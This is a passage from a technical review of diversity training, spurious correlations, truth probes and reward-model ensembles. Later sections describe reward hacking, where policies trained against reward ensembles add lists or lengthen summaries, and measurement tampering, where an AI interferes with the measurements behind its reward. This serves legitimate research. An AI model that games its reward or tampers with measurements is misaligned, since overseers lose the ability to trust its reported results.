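Benoit and colleagues also showed that changing the unlabelled images can reverse which architecture works best. They compared ResNet-18 with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network whose design does not encode which pixels are neighbours. The task was to sort CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes.

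The experiment needed two spurious labellings, one especially easy for MLPs to learn and one especially easy for ResNets. Benoit and colleagues took these from Atanov and colleagues' search for labellings with high agreement scores, then chose about 12,000 training images on which both matched the true labelling. With ordinary training on these images, each kind of network learns the spurious labelling that is easier for it.

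The two sets of target data, of about 24,000 images each, differed in how the true labels related to the spurious ones. In the first set, the true label contradicted the MLP's labelling on every image and matched the ResNet's on half. In the second set, these relations were reversed. D-BAT's second model had the following accuracy on held-out images of the same kind:

| True labels in the target data | MLP | ResNet-18 |
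|---|---|---|
| Always contradict the MLP's labelling | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Always contradict the ResNet's labelling | 55.4% | 77.0% |

This is because D-BAT favors complete disagreement, which helps only when the first model is wrong on nearly all the target images. When Benoit and colleagues gradually shifted the target data from one set to the other, accuracy changed roughly linearly, rising for one architecture and falling for the other.

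A vision transformer and a ResNet-18 showed the same reversal, but less strongly. The transformer scored 76.4% and the ResNet 58.1% on the target data that suited the transformer. On the data that suited the ResNet, the transformer scored 68.1% and the ResNet 79.0%.

These datasets are artificial. To strengthen the effect, the researchers replaced the spurious labels outside the training set with each network's own predictions, a procedure they compare to an adversarial attack. The experiment therefore shows that a complete reversal is possible, but not how often similar reversals happen. It is still a good reason not to assume that an architecture that worked on one dataset will work on another.

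Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture and pretraining method. This might help when networks prefer different features, as they do here, but it would help less when one feature is simplest for all of them. Teney and colleagues wrote in 2021 that changing the architecture has no effect on simplicity bias.

### Features that the extractor has lost

Pagliardini and colleagues object that heads on a pretrained encoder can use only the features the encoder extracts. If simplicity bias has led the encoder to discard a feature, they write, that feature "is effectively lost". This is certainly true if the loss is complete. If an extractor $\phi$ produces the same features for a cow and a camel on the same grass, then $g(\phi(x))$ is the same for both, whatever the head $g$. D-BAT avoids the problem because its second network can learn its own features.

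The objection is strongest for an extractor trained on the biased source data, where recognising the background is enough to fit every label. It is weaker for one trained on ImageNet, whose many classes can't all be told apart by their backgrounds.

Pagliardini and colleagues report one experiment that seems to support it. They trained a network on the pairs of digits, then used a method by Zhang and colleagues to search inside it for a smaller network that used the lower digit. None of the subnetworks they found did better than chance on that digit. They conclude that the original network may have ignored the lower digit completely. But the search method depends on training examples in which the simple cue is sometimes wrong, and the training data had none, so the search could have missed information that was present.

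Researchers who look for such information with suitable labels often find it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on domino images like those in the D-BAT experiments. Even when a network had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, a logistic regression could recover the intended feature from its internal features. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on birds with misleading backgrounds represented the birds almost as well as networks trained without the misleading correlation. Retraining only the last layer on a small, group-balanced dataset greatly improved their worst-group accuracy.

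*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the groups a model classifies worst. Most of group DRO's advantage over ordinary training came from weighting the features better in the last layer. The two methods performed about equally well after the researchers retrained the last layer of both models.

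This answers part of the objection, since poor accuracy does not prove that the extractor has discarded the intended feature. But the feature may not survive training. *Freeze then Train* (2022) finds that ordinary training learns the intended feature well only if that feature predicts the label with much less noise than the spurious one. Otherwise, training can leave the network with worse features than it had after pretraining. If the background always matches the label but the bird is sometimes hard to identify, freezing the pretrained extractor may preserve information about birds that further training would weaken.

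In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical images. They found that retraining can improve worst-group accuracy but that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

Diversity training may miss a feature that logistic regression on balanced data can find, because the balanced data includes labelled examples in which the intended and spurious features disagree, and the source data used to train the heads has none. The tumour classifiers on frozen features did find useful signals without such labelled examples, but their accuracy after the full method ranged from 63.7% to 84.3% across ten extractors that differed only in their random seed.

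Recovering the feature from labels alone can take many labels. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with last-layer retraining on bird and face datasets in which the spurious feature always matched the training label. DivDis did better with 4 target labels than last-layer retraining did with 128. But DivDis had also trained its extractor on unlabelled target images, so the comparison doesn't show whether last-layer retraining did worse because its features were worse or because it had too few labels to find the right features.

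## Smooth heads and heads of limited capacity

Freezing the extractor fixes which features the heads receive, but a flexible head can still react to a faint trace of the camera or memorise individual photographs. Limiting how steeply a head's output changes, or how many different labellings the head can produce, makes this harder. Either limit can also stop the head from using the intended feature if that feature is faint or complicated.

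### A limit on steepness

A two-class head outputs a *logit*, a score whose sign gives the predicted class and whose size gives the confidence. A logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The head's *Lipschitz constant* is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(z)-f(z')|\le L\,\|z-z'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $z$ and $z'$. Suppose the head gives one input a logit of $+m$ and another, at distance $d$, a logit of $-m$. The logit has moved by $2m$, so

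$$L\ge\frac{2m}{d}.$$

For $m=2$ and $d=0.1$, the constant must be at least 40. If it were capped at 10, a head with a logit of 2 on the first input would have a logit of at least 1 on the second, so it would label both "cow".

A cap therefore prevents a head from flipping its answers on target data when a target photograph differs only faintly from a similar source photograph. It does little against a large change, such as a switch from photographs to sketches. If that change moves the features by 10, a constant of 0.4 is enough for a confident flip. A cap also does little for a target photograph that is far from every source photograph, because a smooth head can still give it either label.

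With the earlier extractor, which outputs $4a$, $b$ and $0.1p$ (animal, background and invisible pattern, each $\pm1$), the cap determines which features a head can use confidently. Reversing the animal moves the features by 8, reversing the background by 2 and reversing the pattern by 0.2. To reach logits of $\pm2$ from one feature alone, a head needs a constant of at least 0.5 for the animal, 2 for the background or 20 for the pattern. A cap of 5 therefore allows the animal and the background but not the pattern. A cap of 1 allows only the animal, so a second head has no other feature on which to disagree confidently. If the extractor had instead output $0.1a$ and $4p$, a cap of 5 would have allowed the pattern but not the animal.

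The cap also needs a fixed scale, because training can otherwise get around it by enlarging the extractor's outputs, as it can with the dot-product penalty. Many smoothness penalties are even weaker because they shrink the input gradient only at the training points. A head that is flat around each source photograph can satisfy them and still change steeply somewhere between source and target.

### Counting the labellings of a linear head

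Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact number of labellings open to linear heads. It assumes *general position*, which *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) defines for $p$ features as the condition that any $p$ or fewer of the points are linearly independent. If the boundaries pass through the origin, then, in the form that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives, the heads can label $n$ points in

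$$C(n,p)=2\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

ways. For $p=3$ and $n=20$ this is $2(1+19+171)=382$, out of 1,048,576 possible labellings.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's proof, which adds one point at a time. Take any labelling that the heads can produce. If some boundary that produces it also passes through the new point, a slight tilt either way gives the new point either label. Otherwise only one label is possible. A boundary that must pass through the new point has one dimension fewer in which to vary, so $C(n,p-1)$ labellings leave the new point open, and

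$$C(n+1,p)=C(n,p)+C(n,p-1).$$

With 3 features and 20 points, 40 of the 382 labellings do not determine the label of a 21st point. With 2 features, the number of labellings for $n$ points is only $2n$, which is why 20 straight-line heads could cover the DivDis toy task so well.

The restriction disappears when there are at least as many features as points, because the sum is then $2^n$. A linear head on the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 can fit any labelling of a few hundred photographs in general position, even a random one. With 20,480 photographs, it can still fit about $2^{9600}$ labellings.

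Linear heads have one advantage that the count doesn't measure. If a linear head reads only a colour $c$ and a bit $n$ that marks target data, it can't reverse the colour's effect on the score for target data alone. In the score $w_c c+w_n n$, the bit adds the same amount to every target input, so it can only push them all towards one label. Reversing the colour's effect requires a feature that combines the colour and the bit. A small hidden layer can build one, and a pretrained extractor may already contain something close to it.

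### Which new photographs stay ambiguous

Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend Cover's results to data that occupy few dimensions. They ask when the labels of the known points determine the label of a new one. For points in general position, a randomly chosen achievable labelling leaves the new label undetermined with probability $C(n,p-1)/C(n,p)$. When $p$ is large, this probability stays close to 1 until there are about $2p$ points, and then falls as $1/(n/p-1)$. At ten source photographs per feature, it is about 11%. Real labels probably leave the new label undetermined more often, because most randomly chosen labellings are only just separable, while a wide gap between cows and camels allows many boundaries.

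For low-dimensional data, the important quantity is the number of dimensions the data span, which can be far below the number of features. Curvature raises this number. For example, points on a circle vary in one dimension but span two.

One of their cases closely matches concept ambiguity. If the new point lies outside the span of the known points, its label stays open however many known points there are. In the example with an animal value $a$ and a background value $b$, every source photograph lies on the line $a=b$ but a cow on sand does not, so more source photographs would never settle its label. Limiting the heads to linear functions of $a$ and $b$ therefore removes arbitrary disagreements about cows on grass and keeps the disagreement that diversity methods look for. But a camera trace found only in the target data also lies outside the span, so the heads can still differ just as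 much in how they respond to it.

### Projections, weights and margins

*Statistical learning theory of structured data* also notes that Cover's count applies to points in a subspace, with the dimension of the subspace in place of $p$. Projecting 2,048 features onto 3 fixed directions cuts the number of labellings a linear head can produce for 20 photographs from 1,048,576 to 382, if the projected points are in general position. The directions must be fixed in advance. A low-rank constraint on the weights of a two-class linear head would change nothing, because the head has a single weight vector, which already has rank one.

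In Cover's theorem, every direction counts equally, even one in which the photographs vary by a millionth of a unit. A head needs enormous weights to use such a direction, so a penalty on the weights discourages this. A linear head with weight vector $w$ has Lipschitz constant $\|w\|$, so the same penalty also limits its steepness. If every source photograph has a logit of at least $m$ on the correct side, each lies at least $\gamma=m/\|w\|$ from the boundary, a distance called the *margin*.

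A wide margin limits the heads no matter how many features they read. Suppose they can give $n$ points every possible labelling with margin $\gamma$, and every point $z_i$ lies within distance $R$ of the origin. For labels $y_i=\pm1$ and a weight vector $u$ of length 1, adding up the margins gives

$$n\gamma\le u\cdot\sum_i y_i z_i\le\Big\|\sum_i y_i z_i\Big\|.$$

If coin tosses choose the labels, the mean squared length of the sum on the right is $\sum_i\|z_i\|^2$, which is at most $nR^2$. At least one labelling must therefore have a sum no longer than $R\sqrt n$, and so

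$$n\le\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}=\Big(\frac{R\,\|w\|}{m}\Big)^2.$$

With $R=10$, $\|w\|=1$ and $m=2$, no more than 25 photographs can take every labelling, even with 2,048 features.

### Regularisers without a diversity term

These limits restrict what a head can learn, but nothing in them asks for a second feature. Teney and colleagues tested several on the four-tile collages in 2021. *Dropout* switches off random parts of a network during training. *Jacobian regularisation* penalises the squared length of the input gradient, and another penalty adds up the absolute sizes of its components. *Spectral decoupling* penalises large logits. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the best of 32 models on each test set:

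| Training | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Clothing | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| Dropout | 98.7 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| Absolute gradient penalty | 98.9 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 98.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| Spectral decoupling | 99.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| Gradient diversity penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

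Three of the regularisers have identical scores on the last three tiles, as expected if all their models use only the digit. The paper's text describes every baseline as at chance, but dropout did slightly better than that. It still scored far below the diversity penalty.

A newer regulariser failed in the same way. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) blended pairs of inputs in varying proportions, fitted a polynomial to the network's output along each blend, and penalised the higher-degree terms. The penalty improved ordinary accuracy on several image and text tasks. They then trained a small vision transformer on digit-and-vehicle images like the dominoes in D-BAT's experiments. Randomising the digit cut accuracy to 47.95% with the penalty and 48.05% without it. Randomising the vehicle did not change accuracy in either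 case.

Smoothness might still help as a supplement to a diversity loss, but there is little evidence on the combination. Teney and colleagues tried it once, when they tested how well models detected horses and people in a second photo collection. Adding spectral decoupling to the diversity penalty lowered the AUC from 0.797 to 0.745, about the same as with independent training. The limit on logits may have undone the useful diversity, but this is weak evidence because the comparison uses only one chosen head per method.

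### Control tasks

Counting arguments give a head's capacity in principle. A method from research on language models can measure how easily a head memorises in practice. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a frozen network's internal features to find out what they contain, so it has the same form as a head on a frozen extractor. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether accurate probes read grammatical information from the features or memorise which words go with which labels.

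Their *control task* gives each distinct word a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs. A probe can solve it only by recognising the word and memorising its label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For 45 parts of speech, the figures in per cent and percentage points were:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
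|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes perform nearly the same on the real task, but the large one can memorise almost everything. Fewer hidden units, weight penalties and smaller training sets all improved selectivity at some settings, but dropout did not do so consistently. The rank limit had an effect here because a probe for 45 classes has 45 weight vectors. The larger probes also often mislabelled the "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun, perhaps because they had enough capacity to combine the final "s" with the signs of a name.

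Large probes still often memorise their training data. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 probes with 1,024 hidden units. Of the 591 that fitted their training data almost perfectly, 165 generalised to test data, while the other 426 had only memorised.

Photographs rarely repeat, so a control task for image heads would need to assign random labels to something that recurs as words do, such as each individual animal, or each hospital in a set of tissue images. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a variant that may suit hospitals better. Its probes could do well just by detecting a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so the control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUC exceeded their controls' by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, so they were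 using more than position. Shuffling tumour labels within each hospital would likewise show how much information a head uses beyond the hospital's overall tumour rate.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the representation may help the probe solve the control task, even though the labels are random. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative for two grammatical properties throughout training, because the features revealed a word's identity more readily than either property. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) avoids control tasks and uses different words for training and testing, so memorising words doesn't help. The equivalent for images is to test a head on animals or hospitals absent from its training data.

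High selectivity has a narrower meaning for hypotheses than for probes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it as a sign that the representation really encodes the property being probed. The test can expose a head that memorises, but it can't identify which of several real features a head uses, so a head that uses the background or a hospital's stain could also be highly selective.

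### Between the simplest feature and noise

Tightly limited heads tend to learn the same function. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) warns that small heads on a frozen extractor can converge on similar functions despite different starting weights, and adds a disagreement objective to keep them different. Loosening the limits produces disagreement, but it isn't always useful. In *NeuroTrails* (2025), disagreement rose steadily as the heads shared less of the network, but the most accurate version had a disagreement score of 14.6, compared with 15.4 for fully separate networks and 16.0 for the most divided version.

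Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measured a similar trade-off between features. They treat learning as compression, in which the cost of a model $p$ on $N$ examples is

$$L(p)+N\cdot\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p(y\mid x)],$$

the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. Suppose that a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, a digit rule takes 1,000 and leaves 0.2, and a rule that memorises watermarks takes 5,000 and leaves 0.1. Colour is cheapest up to 3,000 examples, the digit from there to 40,000, and the watermarks beyond that. The intended feature wins only in the middle.

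They tested this on coloured digits with watermarks, varying how complex and how predictive the features were. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. However, the networks switched gradually and used a mixture of features near each switch.

These experiments varied the amount of data for a single network, so they don't directly test a cap on the complexity of diverse heads. The formula still suggests why such a cap is hard to set. When every feature predicts the source labels perfectly, as on the collages, the error term is zero for all of them, so the formula predicts that the network will learn the simplest one at any dataset size. A diversity loss penalizes the second head for copying the first, so the second head should learn the simplest function that avoids the penalty. A cap on complexity helps if the intended feature is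 simpler than the noise. But if a camera trace is simpler than the shape of a cow, tightening the cap rules out the cow's shape before the camera trace.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows such a reversal for ordinary training on digits with a misleading pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD's bias toward the dominant feature helped it learn the digit, and it outperformed Muon, an optimiser that learns both features at the same time. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the same bias led SGD to learn the pixel, and Muon did better.

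## Diverse probes and reward models built on language models

A probe on a language model is usually a linear classifier trained on the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Being linear already limits the probe's capacity, and since the model is frozen, the probe can't change its inputs. Researchers hope to use probes to find out whether a model represents a statement as true, even on questions that people can't check. But without reliable labels, a probe may learn to detect some other prominent feature, and all the probes in a set may detect the same one.

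### Truth probes that find something else

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which trains a truth probe without labels. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's probabilities that these texts are true, the loss is

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

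The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when either probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The method assumes that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of a question. For example, a probe could answer "yes" whenever the question has an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14, so $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$, and the loss is zero. A probe that always gives the opposite of the truth also has zero loss.

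A linear probe can't express every such property, so the result depends on which properties are prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy at classifying the review's sentiment fell to chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

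In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude but not her answer to each question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. Retraining with new seeds therefore produced two hypotheses that a person could tell apart, "the right topic" and "the topic Alice would give", but the loss gave no basis for choosing between them.

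### Ensembles of truth probes

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked whether combining many probes would help. Their hope, similar to that of the diversity methods, was that truth might be one of several prominent features even if it is not the most prominent. They assumed that the user has unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of an easy one (comparing the size of numbers), and a language model that has only been pretrained.

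Most of these experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. In one, the model had to judge which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers added a feature unrelated to correctness in one of three ways:

- **Sycophancy:** the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random.
- **Punctuation:** one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
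- **Tense:** one solution was in the past or future tense.

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Altering the punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and altering the tense changed it by at most 2.

The ensembles combined 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions in the activations or the top principal components of the differences between paired texts. *Consensus weighting* adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that agrees with the current ensemble on half of the examples or fewer. *Easy-to-hard weighting* gives more weight to probes that rank the easy task's labelled examples correctly.

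A two-dimensional example shows how consensus can fail. Suppose the professor's opinion moves the activations by $\pm3$ along one axis and correctness moves them by $\pm1$ along the other. A random probe at angle $\theta$ to the first axis depends more on the professor's opinion than on correctness whenever $|\tan\theta|<3$, which is true of about 80% of directions. Consensus weighting aligns these probes with one another, while their responses to correctness mostly cancel. Adding more probes makes the ensemble match the professor's opinion more reliably.

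Easy-to-hard weighting would work in this example if the easy task had no professor and the model represented correctness along the same axis in both tasks. It would favour probes that point towards "correct", and their responses to the professor would mostly cancel. It could still fail if a real model represents correctness along a different direction in number comparisons than in longer solutions.

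In the experiments, ensembling made predictions more robust to some of the misleading features, but no version was reliable. The clearest success was on political statements that could be true or false and left-wing or right-wing. When prompted for truth, every method except the ensembles of principal components still agreed more with the political labels than with the truth labels. On news comments, ensembles prompted for sexual content still tracked toxicity at least about as closely as sexual content.

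The success with principal components is consistent with the on-manifold results for images because, unlike most random directions, principal components follow the main variations in the data. But this is only one dataset, and other evidence fits less well. Rescaling the probes to have equal variance, so that high-variance directions could not dominate, made accuracy worse when the professor was present.

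Ensembling also did not solve two other problems:

- **Unbalanced data.** The task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no ensemble had an AUC above 0.75. A single probe trained on the easy task reached 0.87 with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B model.
- **Questions without a factual answer.** The researchers mixed mathematics with political value judgements, on which a good probe should be unsure. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from within the mathematics examples. A method that treats both kinds of example alike gets 50%, and no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%.

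In the mixed dataset, CCS separated examples partly by their source dataset. Similar cues that identify the dataset let image classifiers flip their answers on target data, although CCS has no diversity term that would reward flipping.

The reported scores also don't show whether a probe's scale was completely reversed. Unsupervised training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose the direction that gave the higher AUC, which a user without labels could not do.

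### Reward models with shared errors

A *reward model* is a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Developers use its scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the usual model is

$$P(y_2\text{ preferred})=\sigma\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

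Preferences depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so two reward models can differ by any constant for each prompt and still agree on every preference. Rewards of 2 and 1 imply the same 73% preference as rewards of 102 and 101. Unlike moving a classifier's threshold, adding a constant doesn't change any decision. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed most of this freedom by penalising pairs of responses whose rewards don't add up to about zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and measured how much they varied in the difference between two responses' rewards, which constant shifts can't affect.

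Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether shared pretraining leads to shared errors. They pretrained five networks that differed only in their random seeds, then trained each one five times on human preferences to produce 25 reward models. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when responses were chosen to score highly under one reward model, the others built on the same pretrained network scored them higher than those built on different networks did, because they had inherited some of the same mistakes.

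Ensembles with different pretraining were correspondingly better at choosing summaries. With the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a single model beat ordinary summaries 85.3% of the time. Ensembles of five raised this to 87.3% with the same pretraining and 90% with different pretraining. The judge was a larger model trained on the same preferences, so it might share some of the reward models' errors, but a separately trained judge also favoured ensembles.

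The five reward models still shared some errors despite their different pretraining. When a language model was trained against such an ensemble, lists appeared in about 50% of its answers, up from about 8% in the preference data. In another task, its summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble favored these changes, so the problem could not be detected from disagreement among them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction on responses far from their training data.

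Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give formulas for this. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes an error $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and the $u_j$ are independent with equal variance. Then

$$\text{Var}(\text{average error})=\text{Var}(c)+\frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\text{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the mean squared distance of the judges' scores from their average. With four judges and a variance of 1 for both $c$ and $u$, the average's error has a variance of 1.25. With 100 judges it is still 1.01. If the errors are instead fully independent with a variance of 2, four judges bring it down to 0.5, yet they disagree twice as much (1.5 compared with 0.75).

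The scores alone don't determine $c$. If every judge gives long answers one extra point, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. The judges' shared error could therefore be any size, however much they disagree.

In an audit of real models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own random errors look like errors shared by all four. In a separate test on mathematics problems with exact answers, five judges together chose correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and no way of weighting them clearly beat a plain average.

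Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models to train a language model on mathematics. True accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising. The model being trained was one of the four judges, which may have made the reward easier to exploit.

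Reward models built on different base models can differ in ways that people recognise, but these differences need not come from the preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in their values, and reproduced these differences in new reward models while controlling the preference data. Such models may disagree about values because of what their base models learned earlier, even if the preference labels are clear.

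### Reward heads with random differences

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, put 100 reward heads on one language model and used a few labelled examples to choose among them. Some of the researchers who developed this method, HyRe, also developed DivDis, but HyRe has no disagreement loss. Each head's output is the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one. The trainable network learns to compensate for the random one on the preference data. On other inputs it may compensate imperfectly, which leaves the heads with different predictions.

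HyRe then weights each head by $e^{-k}$, where $k$ is its number of mistakes on the new examples. A head with one mistake gets about 7.4 times the weight of a head with three. On RewardBench, a collection of preference tests, the original two-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.4%. Averaging the 100 heads equally gave 87.1%, and reweighting them with ten examples per test gave 89.7%.

The heads' differences also helped in adjusting to a particular goal. Reweighting the heads for harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness preferences from 50.9% to 57.7%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 66.3% to 64.2%. Full retraining for harmlessness raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.3% but cut helpfulness accuracy to 32.1%.

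The paper describes the heads as different valid interpretations of the preference data, but it doesn't identify what any head responds to. It uses principal components to show how models differ, but only on an artificial regression problem. Some of the differences are hard to see as valid interpretations. On a test of mathematical solutions, the best and worst heads differed in accuracy by 96.6 percentage points, so at least one head scored the wrong solution higher almost every time. That head must have detected correctness, or some style that accompanied it, and penalized it.

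Reweighting can still work with such heads because it relies on labels, so nobody has to understand the heads. However, it did not improve on the equal average on four other datasets, two of text and two of images. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that the heads could not produce the behaviour needed there.

### Training language-model classifiers to disagree

Few studies have applied an explicit disagreement objective to language models. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, so the approach isn't limited to images. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train classifiers to disagree selectively and make an early attempt to use this for *measurement tampering detection*.

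*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* describes the problem of an AI system that interferes with the measurements that determine its reward, and knows this when its overseer does not. The ambiguity resembles that of the cows and camels, because "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" fit the same labels in trusted examples and differ only when someone or something has tampered with the measurements.

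The HyRe paper reports that, in early experiments, losses that pushed ensemble members to disagree often made them diverse but inaccurate, because the diversity term could overpower the training labels. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so it's unclear which losses and settings failed.

There seem to be no published tests of reward heads trained with DivDis's or D-BAT's loss. Flipped outputs would be a clear risk if the target data were responses from a language model trained against an earlier reward model. Such responses can be easy to recognise, for instance because they contain lists. A second head could have the same preference for length as the first on ordinary responses and reverse it on responses with lists.

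Preference labels would do little to prevent this, because even good reward models often disagree with them. Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward models agreed with 69.2% of human preferences about helpfulness. If one of these models reversed its answers on a representative 8% of the pairs, its accuracy would fall only to about 66.1%.

The effect of orthogonality penalties is also unknown here. Text consists of discrete words, so it has no equivalent of faint pixel noise, and the penalty would have to use gradients with respect to activations. Many directions in the activations may not correspond to any text, so heads could differ along them and still rank every real response identically. Sharing a frozen language model would not prevent this, and it could also limit useful diversity. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which ensembles of adapters, which can change the features,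 resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

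## Checking whether a disagreement is meaningful

A low diversity loss doesn't show why two heads disagree, so the reason has to be checked separately. The six checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work. Researchers have already used saliency maps and single-feature test sets on diverse classifiers. The other checks are proposals adapted from related work, and there seem to be no published trials of them in this form.

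### Gradients and saliency maps

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's score. Input gradients give the simplest kind, and they exposed the single-pixel models on the collages. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, works with the channels $A^k$ of a convolutional layer, each of which is a coarse grid of activations. For a class score $y$ and a grid with $Z$ positions, it computes

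$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{map}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big).$$

The check needs only the trained heads and a few images. Lee and colleagues tried it on two DivDis heads trained on images that combine a handwritten 0 or 1 with a car or truck. On a randomly chosen source image, both heads gave the same label, but one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. The maps were equally clear for six more random images. Someone who knew that the label referred to the vehicle could choose the right head from a single source image, without any target labels.

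One warning sign that a disagreement is meaningless is a map made of isolated pixels. Another is a pair of heads with the same map on source images but opposite predictions on target images, which is the pattern flipped outputs would produce.

A map can distinguish the digit from the vehicle because they occupy separate parts of the image, but it can't distinguish a cow's coat from its shape, since both are in the same place. Maps can also be wrong about which parts a network uses. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) shows that Grad-CAM can highlight areas that provably have no effect on the output. This happens because $\alpha_k$ averages the gradient over all positions. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at two positions, with a gradient of 2 at the first and 0 at the second, which later layers ignore. Then $\alpha_k=1$, and Grad-CAM marks both positions equally. HiResCAM,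 a variant that multiplies each activation by its own gradient, gives 2 and 0, and was the notable exception to this problem in the paper's tests.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested five other attribution methods on networks that distinguish cats from dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared. The networks trained on the first set clearly used the watermark, because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped predicting the animal. But the methods typically gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for all three groups of networks. Between the first two groups, whether the watermark had predicted the label explained at most 3% of the variation in its importance. The importance maps resembled the output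 of a simple edge detector.

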